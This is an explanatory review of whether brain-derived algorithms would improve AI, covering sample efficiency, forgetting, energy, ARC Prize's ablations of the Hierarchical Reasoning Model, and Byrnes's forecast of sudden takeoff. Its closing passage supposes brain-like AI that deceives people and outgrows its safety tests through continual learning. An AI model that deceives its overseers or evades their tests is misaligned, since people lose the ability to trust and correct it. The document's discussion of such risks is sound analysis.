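Vision is the only function here for which researchers can compare a working program's speed with the brain's. The brain takes 100 milliseconds to recognise a picture, while a simple network takes half a millisecond. If a network as good as a person needed 10¹² operations per picture, and an H100 ran at about a third of its capacity, each picture would take about 3 milliseconds. These figures suggest that one current chip could recognise a picture roughly 30 to 200 times faster than the brain. Specialised chips could increase that speed-up, though it might well be smaller for a program that did everything the visual cortex does.

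Nobody can count the operations needed for planning or reasoning until someone has the algorithm. The first working version might not be faster than a person. According to a comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, chess programs on home computers in 1997 could match the best human players only when given far more time. Later programs overtook people at normal speed because of better methods as well as faster chips.

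## What ported algorithms would add to the AI of 2026, and at what risk

Trained networks now write software and prove theorems, so the case for porting the brain's algorithms rests mostly on what brains still seem to do better. Brains learn from few examples, keep learning without losing old knowledge, and use little power. Astera and Flourish are funding research on all three.

### Learning from few examples

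*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. Companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and even 10 trillion is 50,000 times as much text as a person takes in. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered about 200 million miles.

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, posted on LessWrong in June 2026, argues that most of this gap comes from unfair comparisons. A new driver has already spent 16 years or more learning how objects and people move, whereas a network starts from random weights. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much people rely on such knowledge by disguising the objects in a simple video game. Players who would normally finish in under 2 minutes took more than 20 and explored almost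 at random. Disguising the objects in a related game had little effect on a learning program the team tested, because it had no prior knowledge of ladders or monsters.

The post also counts what a child sees. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, which carry about 10 bits per second each. Both eyes see much the same scene, so the second adds only about 20%:

1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12

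The largest text collections used to train open models hold about 40 trillion tokens, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at 4 bits per token. By this count, a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much information as a model trained on one of these collections.

Byrnes objected in a reply that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss nearly all of this information. Patel makes the same argument, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar one about fluid intelligence. Sight teaches children a lot, but it can't explain how they manage with so few words.

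Another explanation is the brain's size. Larger networks need less data to reach a given level, and the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the performance of language models:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is its number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. For a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to N × D, the error is lowest when the size term (the one with N) is 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data term (the one with D). An infinitely large network would have no size term, so it could reach the same error with a data term 1.82 times as large, which reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

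Patel and *Scaling hypothesis 2* both put the saving at roughly a factor of ten, and Patel concludes that people must be on a different curve. The saving would be larger for many real models, because developers often train a smaller network on more data to make it cheaper to run. By the same formula, the saving could be a factor of about 200 for a network a tenth of the ideal size, trained on ten times the ideal amount of data. That is still far less than 50,000, although nobody knows whether a formula for language models applies to brains.

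### Whether imagined practice counts

The LessWrong post's other main explanation is that people plan and practise in their heads, using a model of how the world works. Some AI systems do this too. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. Its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark, but people still did better on 11 of the games. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 against about 70,000 for a person. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside a simulation of the game that it had learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play.

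Byrnes doubts that this is a fair comparison with people. If a chess program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules but then played 40 million simulated ones, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. People take in nothing new while replaying a memory, so imagined practice uses time they could have spent on real experience. The number of simulated games matters little to an engineer short of real data, but it does matter to someone asking whether the brain has a better algorithm.

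Byrnes also says that no existing general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years with videos, books and virtual worlds, then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post gives a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. But that program would need more than 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. Nobody has tried either experiment.

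The gap is much smaller when a trained model is given a new task. A leading language model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, and the systems that scored high on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 did so by working out unfamiliar environments. Patel replies that even trained models need hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. But Patel cites no controlled measurement, and companies may buy the examples to make their models reliable, not just competent.

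A better learning algorithm would therefore probably add most where data are scarce, as in robotics. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught AI to do complex, open-ended tasks with one. According to the post, known methods should close much of the gap, but mostly by using more computation for each example. In 2025, for instance, Zitong Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had. Adding them to its training data produced up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have produced. Even if the post is right, the brain's algorithm would be worth having if it needs little computation as well as little data.

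### Learning without forgetting

Networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new, because the same weights store both. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts, then tested it on general questions it could answer before. When training changed all the weights, its score on the old questions fell by 89%. When training changed only a small set of added weights, a common way to adapt a model with fewer resources, the score fell by 71%. The team's method stores knowledge in a large number of memory slots and changes only those that matter most for the new facts. The model learned as much this way, and its score fell by 11%.

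People forget too. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had people learn pairs of items, then learn a new partner for each first item. Afterwards, people still remembered about half of the original pairs. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a similar task to an artificial network in 1989, and it lost the old pairs almost completely. Forgetting half the pairs looks worse than the 11% fall in 2025, but the people's task was harder because the new pairs directly conflicted with the old ones.

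In 2026 most AI agents avoid the problem by leaving their weights unchanged and keeping notes or rereading earlier work. This is enough for many office tasks, but it is a poor substitute for practice at a skill that is hard to put into words, and rereading everything takes more computation each time. Lin's method also resembles how the cerebellum and the fly's smell circuit spread information over many cells. Engineers could take that principle from biology, but they can also find it independently.

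### Energy

In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including the energy for cooling and idle machines. A brain running at 20 watts uses that much in 43 seconds, and many people would need longer to write the same answer. This comparison covers only short answers, because long tasks for AI agents use far more energy.

The brain's advantage is clearer in learning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train. At 700 watts per chip, that is about 1.5 million kilowatt-hours, before cooling. A brain uses about 3,150 kilowatt-hours in its first 18 years, less than 1/400 as much. But each person has to learn separately, while one trained model can serve everyone. Spread over ten billion answers, the training energy would come to about 0.15 watt-hours per answer.

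A ported algorithm would keep only part of the brain's energy efficiency. Some of that efficiency comes from the algorithm, since most neurons are silent at any moment, and some comes from the physical material, since synapses, unlike ordinary chips, store information where they use it. If a brain's work takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, an H100 doing the same work would use 35 times as much power as the brain. To match the brain's power use on that chip, the ported algorithm would have to do the work in about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second.

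### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which seemed to learn a great deal from few examples. It has only 27 million weights and learned from about 1,000 puzzles. They reported that it solved 41% of the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC test. They said the brain's way of processing information at several levels and speeds had inspired the design.

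HRM has two modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. They take turns updating a shared internal state, then produce an answer and a score that determines whether the program stops. If it continues, it feeds the answer back in and tries to improve it. Before training, the program makes many altered copies of each puzzle by rotating or flipping the grids and swapping colours. During the test it solves the altered copies too, reverses the alterations in its answers, and chooses the most common answer.

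ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, checked these claims in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). On puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, HRM solved 32%, at a cost of $148.50 for 100 puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it solved 2%. The 32% score was impressive for such a small program, and ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced it.

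| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 public score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Allow one round of improvement instead of none | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow up to eight passes instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on the example grids of the test puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Hardly changes |

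The two modules that made HRM famous as a brain-inspired design contributed little. Even HRM's 5-point lead over the transformer may overstate their value, because HRM used more computation and nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. Refining the answer over repeated passes mattered much more, mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass in the test.

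HRM also learned less general reasoning than the headline suggested. It trains on the example grids of the puzzles it will be tested on, though not on their answers. It uses a label to identify each puzzle, so it can't solve one whose label it has never seen. ARC Prize compares this to an earlier method by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, which trains on each test puzzle separately and solved about 21% without any other training.

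Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau later replaced the two modules with a single network, the Tiny Recursive Model. It has 7 million weights, about a quarter as many as HRM, and according to ARC Prize it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) ask how much of this model's score, too, comes from its design and how much from extra computation during the test or assumptions specific to the puzzles.

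### Telling a brain algorithm from a label

Any brain-inspired design should face the test ARC Prize ran when it replaced the two modules. The test swaps the biological component for an ordinary one, with the same data, training and amount of computation, to see whether performance drops. A high score for the whole system can't show whether the biological component helps, since the useful part may be something its designers barely mention.

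Another useful test is whether the program would have to change if neuroscientists turned out to be wrong about the brain. HRM would run exactly as before if the cortex had no slow and fast levels, and little in its code depends on any measurement of a brain, so by this test it is at most loosely inspired by the brain. The fly's method for finding similar items counts as a port because its main settings came from measurements of the fly.

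A useful algorithm should also keep its advantage on tasks its designers did not choose. A learning rule taken from the cortex would have to learn to play a new game or control a new robot arm with as little practice as a person needs, and less than a trained network would need given the same prior experience. No brain-inspired program described so far has done this.

### Byrnes's forecast of sudden progress

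If a program passed such a test, the consequences might come quickly. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. Byrnes's evidence is that the cortex is uniform, that the genome behind it is small, and that people invented farming, science and computers without any redesign of the brain.

Byrnes guesses that a program with this core could reach human level, at human speed, on about one gaming graphics card, even including its training. He expects the training to take a thousandth of the computation used for leading language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s at full capacity could do that in 23 days, and Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks.

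Carlsmith's estimates suggest that this is possible but optimistic. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second does almost 6 × 10²³ in 18 years, 28 times Byrnes's budget. To stay within that budget, a program that learns as a child does could use only about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, near the bottom of his range. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* puts the requirement much higher, at no less than 1,000 times what the best consumer graphics card can provide.

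Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to outperforming people at nearly everything within two years, and perhaps within a single training run. He estimates this would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Language models start by imitating human writing, so they become useful long before they can match people at everything. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself, and Byrnes thinks whatever lets it reach human level would carry it well beyond. He also expects tens of thousands of groups to have enough computing power, which would make regulating large data centres nearly useless. In 2025 he thought such AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

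According to a long reply to the essay, such an algorithm might exist, but the transition would be slower. Researchers would first find inefficient versions, run them on huge clusters and combine them with language models. Someone would use far more hardware to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The reply also estimates that a program for the board game Go needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. This is good evidence against an instant jump, though a company with idle data centres could quickly supply that much extra computation.

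Events since 2025 have weakened one part of Byrnes's argument. He expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. To show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, he pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize. A language model helped prove the hypothesis 17 months later. The brain may still have a better algorithm, but AI could now help find it, and very capable AI would already exist by the time it was found.

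### What the right algorithm would learn from

One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that a perfect copy of the brain's algorithm might do nothing impressive, because children need 5 to 15 years of experience, most of it with adults who talk to them and correct them. The commenter added that there are no known cases of brilliant feral children. Existing models of the cortex might therefore fail because they lack similar experience, rather than because they are wrong.

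Byrnes answered that these models are so crude that no upbringing could help, and that curious children teach themselves a great deal from books and the internet. He thinks a few virtual worlds and free access to the internet, especially YouTube, would be enough. He also cites deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a sign language with its own grammar although nobody had taught them one.

The case of the Nicaraguan children supports both sides. They developed a grammar without an adult model, which is impressive evidence of what the brain's algorithm can do. But they created the language together, after new schools brought them into contact, and later groups of children made it more systematic. Even the right algorithm may therefore need other learners and time, as well as data.

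This objection applies more to the two-week training than to the algorithm itself. A program can watch recorded videos very quickly, but one that learns from people's reactions must wait for those reactions. Copies that learn in parallel could share some of that experience if someone finds a way to merge what they learn.

### Whether brain research makes AI more dangerous

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a LessWrong essay from 2026, argues that anyone trying to copy a whole human brain will first learn to copy parts of it. AI companies could use these partial copies long before a complete emulation with a person's values exists. Filling the gaps in a partial copy with ordinary training would make it more capable but no more human.

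The history of AI gives this argument little direct support, because few recent advances came from new discoveries about the brain. The essay accepts that little has transferred so far and attributes this to the slow progress of neuroscience, which is plausible but hard to test in advance. With large sums going to Astera and Flourish, someone would at least try to use whatever neuroscientists find.

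Byrnes agrees with the essay's main point, and in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) he hoped researchers would reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner. But he supports making whole-brain connectomes, because he thinks they would reveal more about what people want than about how the cortex learns. The cortex repeats similar circuits, so small studies can already examine most of what a large map would show. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, including some that track loneliness. Researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate the work would take centuries. A connectome could show them which to study first.

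This matters for safety because Byrnes thinks human kindness starts with these inborn drives. A port of the cortex alone could learn but would lack the drives that make most people care about others. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also want maps of the deep-brain circuits for reward, self-control and social behaviour, to help design rewards for AI. They note that existing maps of pieces of mammal brains leave these circuits out.

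Byrnes's case depends on drives being useful for safety but nearly useless for making AI more capable. Marblestone's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in *Asterisk*, gives a reason to doubt this. Marblestone thinks that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules, and that what remains to be learned from the brain is its training signals, the measures of success that guide what each part learns. If those signals also let children learn from so little, mapping the circuits that produce them would speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer. Researchers could test this by training the same program with either ordinary rewards or rewards modelled on an animal's drives, then comparing how fast it learns and how it treats others. Curiosity rewards already help programs explore difficult games, which slightly favours Marblestone's view.

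Supporters of brain-like AI sometimes say it would be easier to align, meaning to give it the goals its makers intend. This is most plausible for a faithful emulation of a particular person, because people who knew that person would have some idea what to expect. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the safety case is weak, because emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than other AI and probably won't be competitive with systems built for the job.

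Contrary to the supporters, Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would be much harder to align than language models and more likely to deceive people. If it keeps learning, a safety test is also less informative, because the program may later learn to do things it couldn't do during the test. Continual learning is one of the main reasons to want the brain's algorithm, so developers can't remove this risk without giving up much of the benefit.
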